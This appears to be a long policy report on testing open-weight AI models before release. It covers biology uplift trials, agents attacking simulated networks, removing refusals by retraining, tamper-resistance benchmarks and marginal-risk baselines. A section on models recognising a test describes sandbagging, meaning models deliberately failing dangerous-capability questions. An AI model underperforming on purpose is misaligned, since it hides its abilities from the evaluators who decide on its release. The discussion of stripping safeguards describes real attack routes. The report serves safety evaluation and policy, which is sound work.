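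A laboratory trial cannot show whether a modest benefit is dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This is the nearest thing to a measure of how uplift translates into risk, but it is informed guesswork from people who had overestimated the models' effect in this trial. Still, a fivefold uplift would mean a completion rate of about 33 per cent, which a trial of this size would almost certainly detect.

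### Why tests on a screen find more uplift

Planning trials have produced more worrying results. In 2025 Anthropic tested how well novices using its models could plan to acquire a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. In one trial, though, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

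Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at Scale AI and SecureBio, ran a larger study on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Some were exams, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and others required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Accuracy was about 5 per cent for novices with only the internet and just over 17 per cent for novices with models, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The researchers describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

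On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models, above the expert virologists' average of about 22 per cent. On a similar exam about human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent with models, while experts scored 31.0 per cent. General molecular biology was the only subject in which experts still scored higher.

The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered all the exam questions, alternating between tasks with and without models, and 47 people with scientific training did the programming tasks. The researchers couldn't rule out that someone in the comparison group secretly used a model. But these flaws probably don't explain a gap this large. Differences between the models probably don't either, since both studies used leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's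 o3 and Claude Opus 4.

The difference lies mostly in what the participants had to produce. A computer-based task requires only an answer, which a model can write, whereas in a laboratory someone also has to carry out the work, and the cells die if the answer was wrong. On the computer-based tasks, novices with models often did worse than the models did alone. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 per cent by itself and the novices using models scored 25.3. A computer-based study therefore partly measures the model's own exam performance, with a person relaying the answers and sometimes making them worse.

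Active Site's participants also had to work out what to ask, whereas an exam gives test-takers the questions. The laboratory results fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that beginners can't tell good guidance from bad. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, as one would expect if they lacked judgement rather than advice. Poor prompting may also have contributed, since 40 per cent of the group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

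Finally, an exam is more sensitive to small improvements than a test that requires people to complete all three core exercises, because an exam adds up the results of many separate questions. Someone who completes two of the three exercises counts as a failure, just like someone who never started.

One task in Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that a model's measured benefit depends on what the comparison group already has. In a long virology problem, both groups received the published paper that describes the central method. The comparison group scored 58.2 per cent and the group using models scored 53.4 per cent, a difference the researchers treat as negligible. They suspect that models usually help with such a task by finding the right literature, although missing instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this result. If they are right, a model adds much less for anyone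 who already knows what to read.

As with Heron's results, the laboratory trial is better evidence about a lone novice, and the computer-based studies are better evidence about someone who has the practical skills and a laboratory but lacks the analytical skills. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, PhD-level biologists who wrote plans earned 64 per cent of the marks with a model and 37 per cent without one, though graders judged none of the plans fully viable. There appears to be no public trial of experts doing laboratory work, which is a serious gap because experts are probably the first people a model could help to do something catastrophic.

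### Letting an agent attack a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

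According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

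Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better on this range. If the two versions had the same true success rate, the later one would still lead by at least this much in about 18 per cent of such comparisons. The evidence is firmer on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. The first version could not complete it, and the later version completed it 3 times out of 10.

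This second range also shows how little a failure proves. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test didn't measure its skill with industrial equipment. Repeated failures can also be due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent will fail every time in about one in twenty sets of ten attempts. More computation might change the result as well, since performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, but a model that fails might still succeed with different software.

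On the other hand, the simulation is easier than a real attack in several ways. The model starts with access to a network that has no defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. As a rough illustration, if defenders had a one-in-twenty chance of catching and stopping the attack at each step, it would get through all 32 steps with probability 0.95^32, or 19 per cent, and a success rate of 60 per cent would fall to about 12 per cent. An agent can also keep retrying in the simulation, while on a real network the first failed attempt may alert the staff.

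AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once given access, and that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The claim is narrow, but attackers can choose their targets, and plenty of organisations have weak defences. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has since shown that agents can get into a real technology company's servers. A range also leaves out human accomplices. Someone with moderate skill might get a stuck agent moving again, so an agent's solo score could understate what the two would achieve together.

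A range is practical for a release threshold because it is fast enough for a developer to test the exact weights it intends to publish many times before every upload. The developer should run these tests as late as possible, because results go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a human expert, had been doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

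### Slow trials and fast releases

Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and by the time the results appeared the following February, the models in the trial were old. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to an account by one of the people behind it, published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models.

The METR account proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers apply to every model in between. Finding skilled organisers is a bigger obstacle than money, since setting up the trial took four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that went on things that don't depend on the number of models tested, and companies could share the bill. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab could perhaps employ a permanent team. It has £100 million of public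 money and up to £200 million in company commitments, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

However, as the METR account points out, twice-yearly trials work only if a developer can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once the weights are public. Staged release offers a way to get the result first. The developer hosts the model for some months, runs the trial during that time, and publishes the weights only if the result is acceptable. Earlier trials can also help. If a new open model is no better than the closed models in an earlier trial, that trial is a reasonable guide to it, provided the developer can show that the models are comparable and that users haven't become much more skilled since.

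### Dangerous tasks that nobody may perform

Researchers cannot lawfully build a biological weapon to test whether a model helps, so trials use stand-in tasks, and someone has to judge how far the results apply to real projects. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, let participants do the exercises separately instead of as one continuous project, and simplified the DNA work. A real project would be harder, so the completion rates in both groups probably overestimate real success. The gain from using a model could be larger or smaller than in the trial.

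The skills carry over, because someone who can't keep harmless cells alive can't keep dangerous ones alive either. Stand-ins are much less informative about obtaining materials in secret, producing at scale and delivering a weapon, the stages where programmes often fail, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* recommends observing how working scientists use AI tools in their own research, where they get stuck and how they recover, as another lawful source of evidence. This would also help fill the gap in evidence on experts, but it wouldn't provide a comparison group unless somebody assigned the tools at random.

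### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might perform worse on purpose. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models, when instructed to, can fail questions about dangerous abilities while answering others normally. A model may fairly easily recognise a cyber range as artificial if it has no staff and no ordinary traffic.

This objection applies only to low results, since a model can't fake a completed attack. Testers can look for mismatches, such as a model that writes excellent code but fails beginners' security exercises. They can also make ranges more realistic. AISI plans to add active monitoring and defenders who respond, which would make its ranges harder and less obviously simulated. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on similar tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability. Trials with people are less vulnerable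 to this problem. In Active Site's trial, beginners asked the models ordinary questions about real experiments for eight weeks. To hide their ability, the models would have had to give subtly bad advice to dozens of people without anyone noticing a pattern.

### Waiting for proof

The most serious objection to a rule based on demonstrated capability is that it allows release until somebody demonstrates harm, which is too late with open weights. Small trials make this worse. If the rule withholds only models that show a statistically significant uplift, a developer can pass by testing only twenty people, because a trial that small will almost never produce a significant result.

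The rule can instead let the developer publish only if the trial's whole 95 per cent interval for uplift lies below the threshold. The next table applies both versions of the rule to Active Site's trial and to Heron's from the opening section.

| Trial | Gain, with 95% interval | Withhold only if the gain is significant | Release only if the interval excludes 10 points | Release only if the interval excludes 5 points |
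|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, 200 novices | +2 points (−7 to +11) | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| Active Site, 153 novices | −1 point (−10 to +7) | Release | Release | Withhold |

Under the stricter rule, a small trial counts against the developer, who therefore has a reason to pay for a larger one. The rule will also delay some harmless models, because a model with no effect could fail the five-point test if the trial was too small. Based on the sample sizes above, passing reliably would probably take several hundred people in each group. A small company might never be able to afford that, so shared trials matter more under this rule.

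The Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. METR defends acting before there is proof on the grounds that safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show they are needed won't have them ready. These companies hosted their models, so they could relax the safeguards if later trials were reassuring. An open-weight developer that wants to act early mostly has to delay the release, so a large trial is more useful to it than to a company that hosts its models.

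## Test the weights without their safeguards

A laboratory trial or a cyber range tests one version of a model. Users of a hosted model will get something close to that version, but people who download weights can train them further, merge them with other models or connect them to new software. The developer is in effect releasing every model that others can make from the original. Toh and Jain point out that a model can pass its evaluation when versions made from it would fail, and nobody has to evaluate those versions before using them. Public repositories already hold millions of models, many of them altered versions of a fairly small number of originals.

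In a worst-case test, testers remove the model's safeguards, draw out its harmful abilities, and then run the exams and agent tests on it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such testing "a crucial step for open-weight releases".

### What a refusal rate measures

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It helps predict how a hosted service will behave, but in an open release it mostly measures a safeguard that users can remove. Casper and colleagues write that removing it may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even if the model was built to resist removal. Many users don't have to do it themselves, since people have already published thousands of open text models altered to stop refusing.

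OpenAI's own tests show that refusals can make a model's score misleading. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b long-answer questions about biological threats. With its safeguards intact, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it not to refuse and gave it extra training in biology, it beat the experts' score of roughly 20 per cent.

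Refusal rates can also rank models' risks in the wrong order. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was set. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. Yet SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude in ability. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, attackers would soon remove the refusals that had made it look safer, and they would have a more capable model than GLM-5.2.

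This problem gets worse as models grow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research group FAR.AI, compares dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards in two model families, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap was wider in the larger models.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published with the model in August 2025, is the first detailed public example of a worst-case test on a leading open model. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the most a capable attacker could get out of the weights in biology and computer security. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from a worrying level in that area.

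OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and perhaps a few million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model of its quality from scratch. To simulate the attack, OpenAI trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in each field.

The closed model for comparison was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

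| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experts' own protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
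| SecureBio's four biology exams, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The extra security training made little difference. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

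OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models without advancing the frontier much. They write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", though OpenAI also weighs threat scenarios and other evidence.

### What the study left open

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the open models they compared it with, so they probably overstated how much it added to what open models could already do. But they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training sets were small, their agent software was basic, and they didn't try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also ran no trial with people, so the study doesn't measure how much a novice would achieve with the altered model.

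METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. The review was narrow because OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days and didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR counted five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented, but not the sixth, which was that OpenAI should set out clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had fixed internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the level that would have stopped the release.

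The reassuring security results are also dated. None of the models in the study could complete a simulated network unaided, but Claude Mythos Preview has since completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step range. The ranges differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. Even so, a developer releasing a stronger open model now can't rely on the finding about gpt-oss.

### Few developers test this way

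In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study for RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation practices designed mainly for closed models miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" criteria (PE1 to PE4) and apply them to 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

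When a family fails these criteria, its developer has published it on evidence too weak for an irreversible decision, though the family is not necessarily dangerous. Casper and colleagues similarly knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under malicious retraining before release. (Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent.) Lack of effort only partly explains this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

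### The result depends on the attacker

Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of attacker. The table applies these tiers to Heron, the hypothetical model from the opening section, using invented scores. Suppose a rule withholds the weights of any model that can complete 30 per cent of a set of simulated network attacks.

| Assumed attacker | What they can do | Heron's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
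| Ordinary user | Run the model with ready-made tools, without changing the weights | 6% | Release |
| Skilled developer | Alter the model on one machine with public software | 22% | Release |
| Professional team | Retrain the whole model and build better agent software | 34% | Withhold |
| Well-resourced actor | Add private data and resources like those of a model developer | 41% | Withhold |

Whether the weights pass or fail depends on which row the rule-setter chooses. The ordinary user's row represents most of the people downloading the model, but it can understate what they could do with it. If a professional team republishes its altered version of Heron, ordinary users can download that version, and their score may rise from 6 per cent to about 34.

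It takes only one team to remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version. If 50 teams could make that version and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent.

The likelihood of republication depends on how the model was altered. Hobbyists routinely share models that no longer refuse, so a rule-setter should assume that everyone will have one. A criminal group or an intelligence agency that has trained a model to break into networks has good reason to keep it private. But people with no bad intentions can also produce specialised versions. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively and releases the weights for others to build on, a case that OpenAI's study didn't cover. Republishing a model also doesn't give others the rest of a team's resources, such as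 its laboratory or experienced staff.

Developers seldom say precisely which attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies. One of them, Magic, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mention only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and several don't describe an attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little on the subject.

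Such vagueness affects the estimated risk. If a model completes a task in 2 per cent of attempts, an attacker who can try five times has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, while one who can try a hundred times has an 87 per cent chance. Zhang proposes that developers specify six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Fixing these in advance would also stop a developer from choosing a weaker attacker after seeing a bad result.

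### Whether the worst case exaggerates the risk

Most people who download a model want a chatbot or a coding assistant, and very few attackers can spend millions of dollars on retraining. Someone with an altered model still has to obtain materials, do the physical work and avoid being caught. A worst-case score can therefore look alarming for a model that would do little harm in practice.

The score also partly reflects the testers' data and computing power. With enough of both, they could train a dangerous ability into a model that had very little of it before. This makes the well-resourced actor, in the bottom row of the table, a poor standard for most rules. An actor with resources like a model developer's might also build its own model, so the release helps it comparatively little. OpenAI's imagined attacker, who can retrain a strong model but can't create one, is a better standard because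 published weights make the biggest difference to someone in that position.

The usual reply is that release is irreversible, so the developer has to consider everyone who might use the weights over the following years, including people with better tools than exist on release day. Work that takes a professional team today may later take one skilled programmer an afternoon.

This is a good reason to measure the worst case, but it doesn't make the worst case typical. A worst-case test estimates what a capable attacker could get from the model. The rule-setter has to estimate separately how many such attackers there are and how many would get through the remaining stages. It would help if developers reported a score for each tier, with refusals removed in every one, instead of a single worst-case figure.

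Worst-case tests can also understate the danger. Tse and colleagues say that these tests give a tighter upper bound on harmful behaviour than ordinary tests do, but any test shows only what its testers managed to draw out, and a better-equipped team might draw out more. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers were at least as capable as the attackers the rule is meant to cover, though a high score is still strong evidence of danger. This uncertainty is one reason to keep a safety margin below the threshold.

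### Safeguards that might survive retraining

Testing the released version would be enough if a developer could build refusals that nobody could remove, but so far nobody has. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and excluded modifications that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. For every model, at least one of the remaining modifications produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

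The limit on lost ability matters because, without it, one model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent as the testers maximised its harmfulness score. A model in that state may agree to any request but can give much less useful help.

The defences mostly failed or did too much damage to the model's general performance. One lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 but also reduced the model's score on the general test from 45 per cent to about 18 per cent. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answering in the wrong format. Another defence reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but no version of it kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

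Developers' claims about such safeguards therefore need checking. Hossain and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training, while outside testers have found that the best withstand several hundred. Their own results come mainly from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, but in limited tests, two larger models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were just as easy to alter. They also tested only defences that rely on refusals. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtering the training data held up better.

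Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal expensive. That protection weakens when someone republishes the modified model. A new safeguard might raise the cost of removal from $50 to $50,000. Few hobbyists would pay that, but if one team does and 10,000 people download its version, the cost is $5 per user. A release rule should therefore credit a safeguard only with resisting attacks that independent testers have tried at full strength, and should assume that once one team has removed it, everyone else can get the modified model.

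## Compare with what is already available

A worst-case test measures what an attacker could do with a model's weights, but not how much the release would change, because the attacker may already be able to do the same with another model or a search engine. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools.

### What marginal risk means

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. It reviews research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, hacking and scams, and finds that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. A study showing that a model gives hazardous advice, for example, is weak evidence of marginal risk unless someone also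 checks what a library or search engine would have provided.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of a method for assessing the risk of an open release. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines the existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk the release would add, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

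The word "marginal" has caused some confusion. Members of the team told a critical reader on the blog AI as Normal Technology that they meant risk compared with the alternatives, not low risk.

NTIA (2024), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, used the same idea in a report that recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them. NTIA counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed weights, from older technologies and smaller models, and from weights already in circulation. In practice, the baseline is therefore the most dangerous existing alternative. But NTIA also warns that it is not wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist.

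### How the baseline changes the answer

In the previous section, a professional team retrained the hypothetical model Heron until it could complete 34 per cent of a set of simulated network attacks. The next table compares that score with four invented baselines.

| Baseline | Attacks completed | Heron's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search and ordinary hacking tools | 4% | +30 points |
| Best open model, retrained in the same way | 31% | +3 points |
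| Best closed model, safeguards on | 9% | +25 points |
| Best closed model, safeguards off | 68% | −34 points |

For an attacker choosing a tool today, the relevant gain from Heron is three points over the best open model, because that model is the strongest alternative they can get. Someone who opposes the release can also truthfully say that Heron adds 30 points, and its developer that it is only half as capable as the best closed model, but neither claim measures the gain over that alternative. The comparison with the best open model is fair only if testers retrain both models, which OpenAI did not do when it compared gpt-oss with other open models.

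Safeguards account for the whole difference between the last two rows. SaferAI's evaluation suggests that they can matter a lot, since GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 in capability but refused none of the tasks it was given. Judged by ability alone, GLM-5.2 adds nothing to what closed models can do, but it adds a lot for someone whose requests Claude refuses. The Next Web reports that SaferAI's Henry Papadatos also distinguishes the frontier of capability from the frontier of risk.

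The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, got more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that required it to build working exploits. Refusals seem to depend heavily on how the user describes the task.

A closed model's safeguards can also be bypassed. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. Testers measuring the closed baseline should therefore try to get round the safeguards, as an attacker would. Their result may not last, since the developer can fix a jailbreak after someone reports it.

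When CAISI compares abilities, it tests American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure how far open models trail closed ones. But a developer that used those scores as its baseline for marginal risk would be comparing its weights with a product ordinary customers can't get.

### How far open models trail

In 2024 NTIA recommended tracking how long open models take to gain abilities that leading closed models already have, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Government testers on both sides of the Atlantic now publish such estimates. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four.

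The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate for hacking in July. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

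AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. CAISI's scores, in per cent, show why.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
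| Building exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matches Mythos Preview on the science questions, although scores this close to 100 leave little room for differences to show. On building exploits, it scores less than two-fifths as high. A threshold based on that science exam would treat the two models as equals, unlike one based on realised capability. Neither AISI nor CAISI estimated a lag in biology, so the best figure here is SaferAI's "few months", which comes from a single evaluator.

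Developers' own comparisons need checking too. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that it keeps private. A company has a reason to place its model near the frontier when looking for customers and further back when defending a release.

Open models have improved since then. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, first as a hosted model. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It was about three months behind the leading models by first success, since Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the attack in April.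 The lag was about five months by average progress, since Kimi K3 did roughly as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

Kimi K3 did much worse on the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. It built none in 41 tasks, and the leading models averaged 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly concludes that the strongest closed models keep a clear advantage in long operations, where a model must recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a finished attack. In August, Z.AI warned that its newer GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking to justify holding back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

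The lag also helps a rule-setter work out what withholding a model would achieve. If a rival will publish an equal model in four months, withholding this one delays open access to its abilities by four months. The delay can still be worthwhile. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Four months is enough to repair many programs, but probably not enough to replace a hospital's old equipment.

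### The Inkling decision

Thinking Machines based its decision to publish the Inkling and Inkling-Small weights mainly on marginal risk. Neither model was among the most capable available, so the company asked whether releasing them would add materially to the risk from existing open models.

Thinking Machines ran three groups of its own tests. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested both what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered harmful requests more broadly, including requests to models that were using software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in text, images and audio, across 17 languages. Thinking Machines says the results in all three groups were in line with those of other open models.

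Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that from existing open models. Where safeguards were the relevant question, none found Inkling's to be meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

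Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

This is more evidence than most open-weight developers produce, but it has gaps. The company's account of the decision gives no scores and doesn't name the models it used for comparison, so outsiders can't use it to check the claim. The altered versions had learned to stop refusing, but OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking, which is closer to what a professional team would do.

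Thinking Machines acknowledges that not advancing the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, for example because it accepts images and audio or is easy to customise. The comparison should also include cost. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek. At those prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

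A new model can add risk even if it is no better, cheaper or easier to use than one already available. Suppose two models can each break into 30 per cent of a group of networks. An attacker with both can still break into only 30 per cent if the models succeed on the same networks, but 51 per cent (1 − 0.7^2) if their successes are independent. Real models presumably fall in between, and testers could check by comparing which tasks each one fails.

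The conclusion about Inkling also depends on what other companies had already published. Thinking Machines argues that defenders already face models at or above Inkling's level. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that this level is acceptable. The company says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and it plans to publish conditions under which it would stop a release.

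### Small steps add up

Suppose a rule permits any release that raises the current risk of serious harm by no more than 5 per cent. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. After ten releases that use the full allowance, the risk is about 1.63 times (1.05^10) what it was at the start.

| Releases | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
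| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |

A hundred mediocre releases may add nothing to the total risk. But the best open model can change quickly. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 in hacking a month after GLM-5.2 came out.

Testers would struggle to detect such small increases. If a model raised novices' completion rate from 10 to 10.5 per cent, a trial would need about 45,000 participants per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula used earlier for uplift trials. Every developer in the series could run an honest trial and find no significant increase.

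*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. The paper warns that moving to the later baseline can make each model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. In the example, a rule with a fixed baseline and a total allowance of 20 per cent would stop the fourth release, which would bring the increase to about 22 per cent.

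Competition can also weaken safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how one company lowering its standards could lead many others to follow at once, or standards could slip so gradually that nobody notices. It also disputes the assumption that copying a careless competitor leaves total risk unchanged. For instance, accidents like bad medical advice probably increase with the number of users.

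The 63 per cent figure assumes that defences don't improve. If they cut the risk by 3 per cent between releases, ten releases raise it by about 20 per cent, since (1.05 × 0.97)^10 is about 1.20. Defences could also improve faster than models do, and open models may help them to. Papadatos doubts that this will be enough, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

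Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for tolerating small increases in capability. It predicts that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that the first deaths will prompt governments to act. Banning open weights before then would use up political support that might be needed elsewhere. The best counterargument, which the essay also gives, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while the effect is still small.

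Suppose, to use invented numbers, that attackers make one attempt every five years on average, and that models take one year to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of at least one attempt during that year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 per cent. If AI also makes attempts ten times as frequent, as the essay's reply to the objection would suggest, the chance rises to 86 per cent. Waiting for a warning is therefore more reasonable for hacking, which happens every day, than for biology. Even a clear warning has limited value with open weights, because a ban would stop only future releases.

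### Relative and absolute thresholds

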